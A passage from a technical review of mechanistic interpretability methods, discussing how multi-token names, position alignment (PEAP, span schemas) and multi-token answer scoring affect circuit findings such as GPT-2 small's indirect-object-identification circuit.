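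Take the sentence "When Mary and Marisol went to the store, Marisol gave a drink to", and assume again that the tokenizer splits "Marisol" into " Mar" and "isol". The subject now takes up positions 3 and 4 (counting from 0), and again positions 10 and 11. If the heads keep their usual habits, they do the following:

| Heads | With John as the subject | With Marisol as the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | copy " John" to " went" | copy " Mar" to "isol", and "isol" to " went" |
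| Duplicate Token Heads | link the second " John" to the first | link " Mar" to " Mar", and "isol" to "isol" |
| Induction Heads | attend from the second " John" to " went" | attend from the second " Mar" to "isol", and from the second "isol" to " went" |

When the subject is John, the evidence that the name has occurred twice is at one position, S2, where the S-Inhibition Heads read it. When the subject is Marisol, split into " Mar" and "isol", the evidence is spread over two positions. Suppose the indirect object is Maribel, split into " Mar" and "ibel". In "When Maribel and Marisol went to the store, Marisol gave a drink to", the token " Mar" occurs three times, so its repetition doesn't reveal which name is the subject. The repetition of "isol" does, but matching on last pieces would fail for two names with the same ending. To handle every pair of names, the Duplicate Token Heads would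 have to compare whole names, but those in the earliest layers may have only the pieces to work with.

Induction Heads continue sequences that have occurred before. At the second " Mar", they would attend to the "isol" that followed the first one, which helps predict the rest of the name. This is different from signalling a repeated subject. A researcher who patched these heads at " Mar" might find a large effect and attribute it to the IOI circuit, when the heads were only completing the name.

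A multi-token name causes more trouble when it is the answer. In "When Marisol and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the Name Mover Heads have to raise the score of " Mar". They could attend to " Mar" and copy it, but that position comes before "isol", so nothing there identifies the name as Marisol. They could instead attend to "isol", where the whole name should be represented, but then they would have to output a different token from the one they attend to. Feucht and colleagues' probes suggest that information about the earlier token is hard to read at such a position, at least in the Llama models. Once the model has produced " Mar", an Induction Head could supply "isol" without the rest of the IOI circuit.

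The S-Inhibition Heads mainly signal where the subject first appeared. For a two-token name, that signal would have to steer the Name Mover Heads away from both tokens. If it covered only one, the Name Mover Heads could still copy the other, and the logit difference would shrink even though every head in the published circuit was working as described.

A direct test would keep Wang and colleagues' templates, replace the names with two-token names of similar frequency, and check whether the 26 heads still recover most of the logit difference. If they did, the filter would have hidden little that matters to the circuit. If faithfulness fell, the researcher would still have to find out whether the circuit lacked assembly heads or the published heads were acting at new positions.

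### Addition with longer numbers

Arithmetic offers a partial test of how token length affects circuit findings. Zhang and colleagues reported that Gemma-2's tokenizer splits numbers into individual digits, so a dataset for a Gemma-2 model that allowed only single-token operands would contain no sum larger than 9 + 9.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in gemma-2-2b with numbers of one to eight digits. The lengths of the two numbers define 64 subtasks. For example, "47 + 5 =" belongs to the subtask that adds a one-digit number to a two-digit number. The single-token rule would leave only one of the 64 subtasks.

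For each subtask, Sun measured how much the score changed when he ablated each of the model's more than 79,000 connections, and ranked the connections by that change. He then compared the rankings of every two subtasks by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Treating a correlation of at least 0.6 as a match, he found roughly five groups of subtasks:

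- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of groups depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one group, which suggests that a common set of components matters for addition in general. At 0.6 the number of groups starts to rise steeply, and as the threshold approaches 1 every subtask becomes its own group. Rank correlation also gives the order of the thousands of unimportant connections as much weight as the order of the few important ones, so some disagreement may be noise. The groups are probably still real, because they also appear in a plot of the 64 rankings that uses no threshold.

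They also match differences in accuracy. Sun tested 1,000 problems per subtask and found that gemma-2-2b was more accurate when the longer number came first. In some cases, swapping the lengths changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. If the model applied one procedure to every sum, there would be no reason for the order to affect its accuracy.

The sentence pattern stays the same throughout, so this tests the effect of length, not the template. It doesn't isolate the effect of the token filter, though, because a longer number has more tokens and also makes the sum harder. Names don't have this problem, since "Marisol" isn't harder than "Mary" in the way that 48,213 is harder to add than 4. Sun's result shows that a circuit found on the shortest inputs may not describe longer ones, but not how much of the change comes from the tokens.

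### What an average over 100 names hides

A circuit can also fail on names that pass the filter. The analysis that found GPT-2 small failing on names such as Lisa and Katie covered every string that fits Wang and colleagues' templates and word lists with the subject named first, about 9 million in all. It counted a string as wrong if the model scored the subject above the indirect object:

| Model | Wrong strings | Share |
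|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 125,000 | 1.348% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,143 | 0.044% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5,986 | 0.064% |

GPT-2 small's errors are concentrated on certain pairs of names. When Lisa is the subject and Katie the indirect object, the logit difference averages 0.02, compared with 1.82 when Lisa is paired with the other indirect objects. The standard deviation for the Lisa and Katie pair is 1.19, so the model probably picks the wrong name in about half of these sentences. The average is also below 0.3 when Lisa is the subject and the indirect object is Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. The same search found no interesting patterns in the two larger models.

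This run uses only single-token names and the original templates, so it tests neither the filter nor a change of template. It does show how much an average over a word list can hide. The 100 names form 9,900 ordered pairs, so a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including Lisa and Katie in those roles. Multi-token names may well have higher error rates, since they tend to be rarer, but this run includes none.

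Circuit researchers often set the errors aside because they are rare. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives them no special treatment on the grounds that the model is about 99% accurate. The study finds circuits using 25 IOI prompts and evaluates them on another 100. At an error rate of 1.348%, a sample of 25 prompts has a 71% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 100 would contain about one on average.

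Like the choice of names, the choice of object can affect the result without any change in token count, though researchers usually treat objects as interchangeable. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gives away "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with the other seven objects. Across five random versions of the dataset, the failure rate for the keys ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. The study counts a trial as a success only if the first word the model writes is the right name. "The keys to" often leads to "the", as in "the keys to the house", so many of these failures may not involve the wrong name. A logit difference between two names would not detect failures of that kind.

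### Changing the sentence

The order of the two names affects how GPT-2 small solves IOI. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model got right, instead of one for the whole dataset, and then grouped the circuits by similarity. The prompts had 15 wordings, each with the indirect object first or the subject first. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean groups, one for each order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

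GPT-2 small uses the same Name Mover Head in layer 9 for both groups of prompts, but the head receives different signals. When the sentence begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and the answer is Kelly, four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the answer comes first, that signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. An automated procedure wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. However, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses a different method and similarly reports that a feature for the name right after "and" guides the Name Mover Heads when the answer comes second, but not when it comes first.

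These are effects of the template. Franco and colleagues' method would also be an incomplete tool for studying the filter, because it doesn't trace what causes a feed-forward layer to produce a signal, and by Busigin and Pinter's account, these layers carry out half of the assembly of a split word.

Templates can also hide a flaw in the explanation of a circuit. In every IOI template the indirect object occurs once, so the rule "cross out the name that occurs twice" always works. It fails on "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", where both names occur twice. In an informal test with 128 matched pairs of prompts, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name 94.5% of the time when the park shared the indirect object's name, compared with 95.4% when the park had a neutral name such as Cedar Park. The Duplicate Token Heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly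 as to a repeated subject, but the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". All the names in the test were single tokens, so finding the flaw did not require relaxing the filter.

### Several circuits in one dataset

Standard methods return a single circuit even if the model handles different prompts in a dataset in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition with entity binding, a task where the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding,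 and nearly all its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on a mixed dataset is therefore not evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of it.

They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of four tasks by changing the complexity (two or three people in an IOI sentence), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it remained faithful on another variant of the same task, allowing for noise. The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

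| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred in both directions. When only one circuit transfers, the model may use the same mechanism with extra steps for the harder variant, or two mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

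Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits. The automatic version of their method separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. In the other cases, its groups were not consistently better than random ones.

This work tests variants of the template, none of which changes the number of tokens in a name, and for addition Rai and colleagues required both the operands and the answer to be single tokens. But the mixing result matters to anyone who relaxes the filter. If a researcher adds 50 two-token names to a list of 100 single-token names and finds one circuit with high faithfulness, that circuit could be a blend of two mechanisms. To find out, the researcher has to look for a circuit on each kind of name separately and test it on the other kind. If longer names need the usual circuit plus some assembly heads,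 the circuit found on two-token names should work on single-token names, but the circuit found on single-token names should fail on two-token names.

### When a narrow dataset is enough

In a narrow dataset, two prompts can differ in only one word, so a change in the logit difference has few possible causes. If researchers also varied token counts, sentence patterns and word frequency, patching results would be much harder to interpret, and the first circuit studies might not have found a circuit.

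Findings from a narrow dataset can carry over to other prompts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the IOI circuit shares about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task where the model must name the colour of one object in a list. Adjusting four attention heads to make the Colored Objects circuit behave more like the IOI circuit raised accuracy on that task from 49.6% to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from their interactions in the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that some of the IOI heads have functions that aren't specific to the IOI task, but it doesn't settle whether the same heads can handle a name split into two tokens.

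A narrow dataset is a fair first step if the claim is equally narrow. Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that 26 heads in GPT-2 small recover 87% of the average logit difference under their ablation method, for 15 templates and 100 single-token English names. The results on name order and on Lisa and Katie already suggest that this is not a complete account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, even for single-token names. Extending the finding to names in general would require an experiment that varies the number of tokens per name.

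## Names and phrases of varying length in the prompt

A researcher who allows names like Marisol into a dataset gets prompts of different lengths, and has to decide how to combine results from positions that no longer match. There are four common approaches:

| Approach | Extra work | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum each component's scores over all positions | none | where in the prompt the component matters, and some accuracy in the ranking |
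| Align a few named roles, such as S2 and END | finding each role in every prompt | effects at all other positions |
| Act only on the last token of a name | finding that token | what the earlier pieces contribute |
| Align spans, so that a whole name or phrase counts as one unit | labelling every token | differences between the tokens in a span |

These approaches combine results across prompts, but most patching methods still need the two prompts in a pair to be the same length. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that automates circuit searches, enforces this and checks for single-token answers before a search starts.

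### Summing over positions

Automated searches often score edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another component's input. An edge's score estimates how much the logit difference would change if the edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. Each edge has a score at every position, and researchers can add these up to get one number per edge, then average that number over prompts of any length.

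Summing an edge's scores across positions can misrank it in two ways. Cancellation occurs when an edge has effects of opposite sign at different positions. An edge that scores 1.0 at S2 and −0.9 at the indirect object has a total of 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.3 at a single position. Overestimation occurs when small effects add up. An edge that scores 0.05 at each of 14 positions has a total of 0.7, so it ranks above an edge that scores 0.5 at END and 0 elsewhere.

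Haklay and colleagues measured both faults on IOI in GPT-2 small. They took as their reference a ranking based on absolute scores, summed over positions and prompts, in which opposite signs cannot cancel. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that sums the signed scores within each prompt before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared it with a ranking that uses only the largest absolute score in each prompt. As a control, they applied one ranking method to three different subsets of the data. The table shows what percentage of the top edges in one ranking were missing from the other:

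| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The method of combining positions therefore changes the ranking several times as much as the choice of prompts does. These figures don't show which ranking finds the better circuit; that requires a faithfulness test.

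Summing scores over positions remains the simplest option when whole sentences differ. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) studies how a model recalls one fact under several phrasings by scoring features, which are patterns that researchers extract from the model's activations. Because positions differ between phrasings, it sums each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt and then combines these sums across prompts. It discards any feature whose overall direction changes between phrasings, but this doesn't catch a feature that pushes in opposite directions at two positions of the same prompt if its net direction stays the same.

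### Named roles and last tokens

The roles in the IOI circuit (IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END) each refer to one token. With longer names, a researcher can give the pieces of a name their own roles. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models process drug names, does this by measuring the effect of patching separately for different tokens of the name and of the text after it. For the medical model Meditron3, the largest effects on one task were:

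| Token | Layer with the largest effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the name | 1 | 0.0035 |
| Second-to-last token of the name | 3 | 0.0858 |
| Last token of the name | 4 | 0.1764 |
| First token after the name | 14 | 0.0105 |
| Last token of the prompt | 25 | 0.2734 |

The last token of the name matters most, as expected if the model assembles the name there. But the effect at the second-to-last token is about half as large, and patching only the last token would miss it. It also appears one layer earlier, which fits the idea that the model is still passing information to the last token at that point.

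Roles like these let a researcher average over names of different lengths, but not patch a short name into a long one. The drug study compared each real name with three variants containing made-up parts. It kept only the 168 sets in which the four names had the same number of tokens as each other and the four prompts did too.

Looking at a single position can also hide effects spread over many. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares patching at the last token of the prompt with patching at all 34 positions at once. Attention in layer 18 had no visible effect at the last token but was a major contributor when all positions were patched. A group of middle-layer components also appeared only when all positions were patched.

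### Position-aware edge attribution patching

Patching every edge separately would take a very large number of runs, so automated searches often use an approximation called edge attribution patching. Let **z** be the output of a component on the original prompt and **z′** its output on the corrupted prompt. Let **g** be the gradient of the metric at the input of the component that receives this output. The gradient says how much the logit difference would change for a small change in each number of that input. The score of the edge is then

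score ≈ (**z′** − **z**) · **g**

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the change in logit difference as linear. If the output changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.7), the change is (−0.6, 0.2). With a gradient of (2, 1), the score is −1.2 + 0.2 = −1.0, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges.

The formula holds only when both components are at the same position. Attention heads move information between positions, and a circuit that includes positions has to include that movement. Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), from Haklay and colleagues, therefore treats a head at each position as a separate node and adds edges between positions.

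At position *t*, a head compares a query vector **q** from that position with a key vector **k** from each position up to *t*. The results give weights *a*₁ to *a*ₜ that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors **v** from the same positions and multiplies it by an output matrix *W*:

**z** = *W*(*a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … + *a*ₜ**v**ₜ)

An earlier position can affect this output through its value, which is the information the head copies, or through its key, which determines how much attention the position gets. The query determines what the head looks for. PEAP scores all three kinds of edge:

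1. Run the model on the original prompt and the corrupted one, and save the activations.
2. For one head at one position, replace a single value, key or query vector with its version from the corrupted prompt.
3. Recompute the head's output **z′** from the attention formula, without rerunning the rest of the model.
4. Multiply the change in output by the gradient of the metric at the head's output.
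5. Score the edges within a position by the ordinary formula.

In the Mary and John sentence, replacing an S-Inhibition Head's value vector at S2 measures how much the head's output at END relies on what it copies from the second "John". Each other position the head could copy from gets a separate score.

A greedy procedure then builds the circuit. It starts from the model's output at END and repeatedly adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. After a chosen number of steps, it removes every component that has no path from the input.

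Separating positions makes the graph much larger. For IOI prompts that name the indirect object first, the graph averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Even so, on the greater-than task, Haklay and colleagues found that PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of position-agnostic ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this difference follows from the definition, since a position-agnostic circuit has to include each chosen edge at every position.

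Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied PEAP to five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to study how they rate text. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. They still matched the token counts within each pair. The clean prompt deserved the higher rating in only half of the pairs, so they corrected the signs to keep the scores from cancelling across pairs. To compare circuits from different tasks, they discarded the positions, because position 20 in one task has no counterpart in another.

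### Grouping tokens into spans

PEAP gives scores for positions in one prompt. Averaging them over greater-than prompts is easy because every prompt has the same layout. For datasets without a common layout, Haklay and colleagues introduced the schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. Each span covers a run of consecutive tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one span. Their hand-made schema for IOI divides the 14 tokens of the Mary and John sentence into nine spans:

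- prefix: "When"
- IO: "Mary"
- and: "and"
- S1: "John"
- S1+1: "went"
- first action: "to the store,"
- S2: "John"
- second action: "gave a drink"
- to: "to"

The search then runs on an abstract graph with one position per span. An edge in this graph, such as the one from S2 to the final "to" through a given head, stands for all the token-level edges from a token in the one span to a token in the other. Its score is the sum of their scores in each prompt, averaged over the prompts:

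schema score = (1/*N*) × Σ over prompts (Σ over matching token pairs of the PEAP score)

where *N* is the number of prompts. The greedy procedure builds a circuit from these scores. To test its faithfulness on a particular prompt, the researchers translate each edge back into all the token-level edges it stands for and ablate everything else.

Suppose a dataset has two prompts, one with John as the subject and one with Marisol, split into " Mar" and "isol". The indirect object is Mary in both. The table gives invented scores for edges through three heads:

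| Edge between spans | John | Marisol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 to END | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.7 |
| S1 to S2 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| S1 to END | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.0 | 0.1 |

From S2 to END, there is one token-level edge for John and two for Marisol, one from each piece of the name. From S1 to S2, there are four for Marisol, because each piece of the first mention can affect each piece of the second. If the circuit includes the edge from S2 to END, translating it back to tokens gives one edge in John's prompt and two in Marisol's, including the edge from " Mar" that scored only 0.1.

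Cancellation can still occur on a smaller scale, as it does on the edge from S1 to END. In Marisol's prompt, the two pieces have strong effects in opposite directions that sum to zero. Longer names also add more terms to the sums, so small effects add up as they do when a researcher sums over the whole prompt.

### Schemas made by people and by a language model

Writing a schema takes knowledge of both the task and the model, and applying it means labelling every prompt. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do both. They gave it three groups of five prompts, asked for a schema for each group, then asked it to merge the three. They accepted the merged schema if Claude could apply it validly to at least 80% of the sampled prompts, and otherwise they started again. An application was valid if all spans were present in the right order and each token was in one span. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o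 did not apply schemas reliably enough.

The results varied between runs, and in one run on IOI only 48.1% of the prompts had a valid division into spans. The researchers did three runs for each task and kept the best one, which had valid divisions for at least 90% of the prompts. In the runs they kept, 81.5% to 100% of Claude's span labels matched those of a person who applied the same schema.

A schema that reads well can still group tokens that the model treats differently. One of the paper's examples puts "Jason and Crystal" in a single span for the primary subjects, so the scores can't show whether a head attends to Jason or to Crystal. The IOI task depends on that distinction.

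Haklay and colleagues added a saliency mask to give Claude information about the model under study. They multiplied each token's input vector by the gradient of the metric with respect to that vector, took the size of the result, and converted these sizes into shares that add up to one. They marked a token as important if its share exceeded 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt. In the 15-token prompt "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", the mask marked the three names and "afterwards". They told Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marked it in many prompts.

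### Tests on three tasks

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Their main measure was how often the circuit's top prediction was the same as the full model's. Circuits based on schemas reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than position-agnostic ones in all four combinations of task and model:

| Task | Model | Effect of the schema's source |
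|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | With the mask, Claude's schema did about as well as the hand-made one. Without it, small circuits were less faithful. |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Claude's schemas came close to the hand-made one. |
| IOI | Llama-3-8B | Claude's schemas did slightly better in the main run, with no significant difference across all three runs. |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | The mask consistently improved Claude's schema and made it comparable to the hand-made one. |

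On the greater-than task, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span without the mask, but with the mask it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the hand-made schema does. The model needs the last two digits to choose the ending, so a single span for the whole year hides which token matters.

Winobias tests for gender bias using pairs of professions such as doctor and nurse. To find the components behind the bias, the researchers kept only prompts on which Llama-3-8B chose the wrong profession because of a stereotype. Some small circuits often gave the right answer on these prompts, but the biased answer returned as the circuits grew. A circuit with high faithfulness on this task therefore reproduces the model's mistake.

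None of these tests varied the number of tokens in a name. The greater-than prompts all had the same length, the IOI names came from the single-token list of Wang and colleagues, and the Winobias professions were also single tokens. Other phrases did vary in length, such as the action between the two mentions of the subject. The paper's example of a two-word noun, "Black Plague" in place of "war", only illustrates the idea. The results are good evidence that schemas can handle phrases of varying length, but they don't show whether a schema works for names of one, two and three tokens.

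### Methods that don't use positions

Some newer methods avoid the alignment problem by ignoring positions. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks attention heads and feed-forward weight matrices using gradients with respect to the model's weights. The method averages these gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, finds directions that the averaged gradients share within each layer, and scores each component by how much it contributes to those directions. Weights have no position, so the paraphrases can have any length. The ranking also needs no corrupted prompts. The ten heads it ranked highest for IOI in GPT-2 small all belong to the published circuit.

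This approach doesn't replace a schema. It can't show which token a head acts at, and a weight's gradient sums the contributions from all positions, so effects of opposite sign can still cancel. The researchers also tested the ranking by replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts, so they still needed prompt pairs.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, also rank whole heads, 144 of them in GPT-2 small. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together because a backup head can take over when another head is patched alone. On IOI, patching the Name Mover Heads as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When the researchers also kept other heads from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.60 for the backups. Position-aware edge scores, which estimate the effect of one edge at a time,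 can miss such interactions even if the spans are right.

### Using spans for long names

Three limits of schemas matter for a dataset with names of different lengths:

- The spans must occur in the same order in every prompt. A dataset with the indirect object sometimes first and sometimes second needs two schemas and two circuits.
- There is no agreed standard for a good schema. Haklay and colleagues compare schemas by the faithfulness and size of the resulting circuits, so a researcher finds out whether a schema is suitable only after running the search.
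- The sum over a span hides which token of a name matters.

A researcher can lose less detail within a name by giving it two spans, one for its last token and one for any earlier tokens. For a one-token name like John, the span for earlier tokens is empty. Haklay and colleagues allow empty spans, though they first ask Claude to avoid them. An empty span contributes zero to the average, so if half of the subjects have one token, the average score for the earlier tokens is half of what it is among the longer names. The researcher can avoid this by averaging only over prompts where the span has tokens, or by reporting the two groups separately. In a templated dataset, the researcher doesn't need a language model to apply the schema, because the code that fills the slots can record which tokens each word produced.

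A model may process short and long names in the same way even if the circuits found for them look different. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which the model continues a sequence of tokens that occurred earlier in the prompt. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, and found larger circuits for rare tokens. But edges found on one band also improved performance on the others, and in models above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Long names tend to be rare, so a larger circuit for them is weak evidence of a separate mechanism until the researcher has tested each circuit on the other kind of name. The study did not look for differences between token positions, and a mechanism for assembling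 names would most likely show up as such a difference.

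## Scoring answers of several tokens

Aligning spans lets a researcher put the name Marisol in a prompt, but an ordinary logit difference still can't score the whole name as the answer. There are five common ways around this, listed here from the cheapest to the most complete:

| Score | What it covers | Model runs for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First token | the first token of each answer | one |
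| Multiple choice | the letter of an option | one, on a longer prompt |
| Product of probabilities | every token of the answer | one per answer |
| Average log probability | every token, adjusted for length | one per answer |
| Ranking of a fixed list | every token of every candidate | one per candidate |

The last three use teacher forcing. The researcher appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once on the whole string without generating any text, and reads off the probability of each answer token given the correct tokens before it.

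### One prompt under three scores

Take the prompt "When Marisol and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Suppose the model gives " John" a probability of 0.20 and " Mar" 0.30, and after " Mar" it gives "isol" 0.50.

| Score | John | Marisol | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.20 | 0.30 | Marisol |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | John |
| Geometric mean | 0.20 | √0.15 ≈ 0.39 | Marisol |

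The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes the whole name. The first-token score also includes the probability of every other name that starts with " Mar", such as Maribel. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* probabilities, or equivalently the exponential of their mean logarithm. It removes the penalty for length, which makes long answers easier to compare, but the resulting 0.39 is not the probability of any text the model might write.

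The model gets this prompt wrong under the product score but right under the other two. A researcher who keeps only the prompts that the model gets right would therefore build a different dataset depending on the score.

The scores also lead to different circuits. A circuit found by scoring the first token explains only why the model prefers " Mar" to " John" at END, and would probably contain the Name Mover Heads.

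A circuit found with the product of the token probabilities also covers the step from " Mar" to "isol", which can dominate the score. Suppose that ablating a Name Mover Head lowers the probability of " Mar" from 0.30 to 0.10, and ablating an Induction Head lowers that of "isol" from 0.50 to 0.05. The log probability of the whole name falls by 1.1 for the Name Mover Head and by 2.3 for the Induction Head. The Induction Head ranks higher, although it only completes a name that the model has already chosen.

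The geometric mean halves both effects, so their order stays the same. But it causes a problem when the researcher subtracts the score of a shorter answer. Suppose a component doubles the probability of the first token of every name. Under the product, the log probabilities of John and Marisol both rise by 0.69, so their difference does not change. Under the mean, John's rises by 0.69 and Marisol's by only 0.35, so a component that treats both names alike appears to favour John. Averaging therefore loses the main advantage of a logit difference whenever the two answers differ in length.

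### Reasons for stopping at the first token

*Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorization in reasoning tasks, gives two reasons for scoring only the first answer token. In one task the prompt ends in an equals sign, and the study treats the first token after it as the point where the model shifts from memorizing to generalizing. It also reports that patching the last position of the prompt affects the prediction more than patching any other position. The patching result supports this choice less than it seems to, because the model computes the first answer token at that position, and the result gives little evidence about where it computes the rest of the answer.

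In the study's other task, the researchers added every answer to the tokenizer's vocabulary, so each answer became one token. This removes the need to score several tokens per answer, but a model has to learn the new tokens before it can use them, so the method suits models that the researchers train themselves.

The first token is a reasonable score if it already separates the answers and the claim is only about how the model starts.

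### Turning the answer into a letter

A researcher can also list the possible answers in the prompt and ask for a letter. The answer to "Who received the drink? A. John B. Marisol" is " A" or " B", however many tokens the names have. Both letters are single tokens in most tokenizers, so the researcher can use the usual logit difference.

With the new prompt, the model must still work out who received the drink, but it also has to find that name in the list and output the letter next to it. A circuit for this prompt includes the second step and may lack heads that copy a name to the output, such as the IOI circuit's Name Mover Heads.

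The benchmark Arad and colleagues used for their competition has two kinds of multiple-choice task. In one, the question states an object's colour ("A box is brown"), so the model only has to match that colour to a letter. The other uses school science questions, which also require knowledge. Their results suggest that circuits for multiple-choice prompts are harder to find. They measured how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model, with 0 meaning no difference. For Llama-3.1 8B and one widely used search method, the distance was 0.01 on IOI, 0.14 on the colour questions, 0.11 on the easier science questions and 0.22 on the harder ones. Circuits chosen at random scored 0.74.

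In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each question in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their score is the probability of the correct letter minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a standard search needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 connections to do better than a random selection on astronomy questions. When the search also used paraphrases of the question, it found much smaller circuits. On average, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question.

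Letters bring a difficulty of their own, because a model can prefer an option for its place in the list. In one of Wu and Barez's examples, the score was 0.96 on the original question and still 0.53 after they had removed the key information from it. The usual faithfulness score divides by the difference between these two numbers, so a small difference produces extreme values. A circuit that scored −0.13 on this question had a faithfulness of about −1.5. Wu and Barez replaced the formula with

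1 − min( |model − circuit| / |model − corrupted| , 1 )

where each term is the score on the question. The result always lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the circuit matches the model, and it falls equally whether the circuit does worse than the model or better. For the example it is 0.

Patching can also make the model unlikely to answer with either letter. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models apply conditional rules given in the prompt, therefore counts a patch as changing the answer only if " A" and " B" together keep a probability of at least 0.30. If a patch leaves " A" with 0.02 and " B" with 0.05, the higher score for " B" isn't evidence of how the model applies the rule, because the model would almost certainly write something else.

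### Patching with the whole answer as the score

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies how a model that takes images and text reads values from bar charts. The answers are numbers, often of several tokens, and the study scores all of them with teacher forcing. The score of an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is the sum of the log probabilities:

S(*a*) = log P(*a*₁) + log P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log P(*a*ₙ | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)

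Each probability also depends on the chart and the question. For every chart there is a counterfactual version with a different correct answer. The researchers take the margin M, which is the score of the original answer minus the score of the counterfactual one, on three runs: the original, the counterfactual, and the counterfactual with activations patched in from the original. They then compute

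R = (M_patched − M_counterfactual) / (M_original − M_counterfactual)

If the margins are 6 for the original run, −4 for the counterfactual run and 1 for the patched run, R is 5/10, so the patch restores half of the difference. The researchers patch the image tokens, single layers, or windows of two or four neighbouring layers.

The subtraction makes this score less sensitive to length than the example with John and Marisol suggests. If the original answer is one token longer than the counterfactual one, the extra token lowers the margin in all three runs, and this effect cancels in R to the extent that it is the same in each run. Length therefore matters more for deciding which answer the model prefers than for measuring how much a patch restores.

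Comparing two answers of several tokens takes two runs for every patch, one to score each answer. A logit difference between single-token answers needs only one run, because one set of logits contains both answers. In GPT-2 small, patching each of the 144 heads once takes 144 runs per prompt with single-token answers and 288 with two longer answers.

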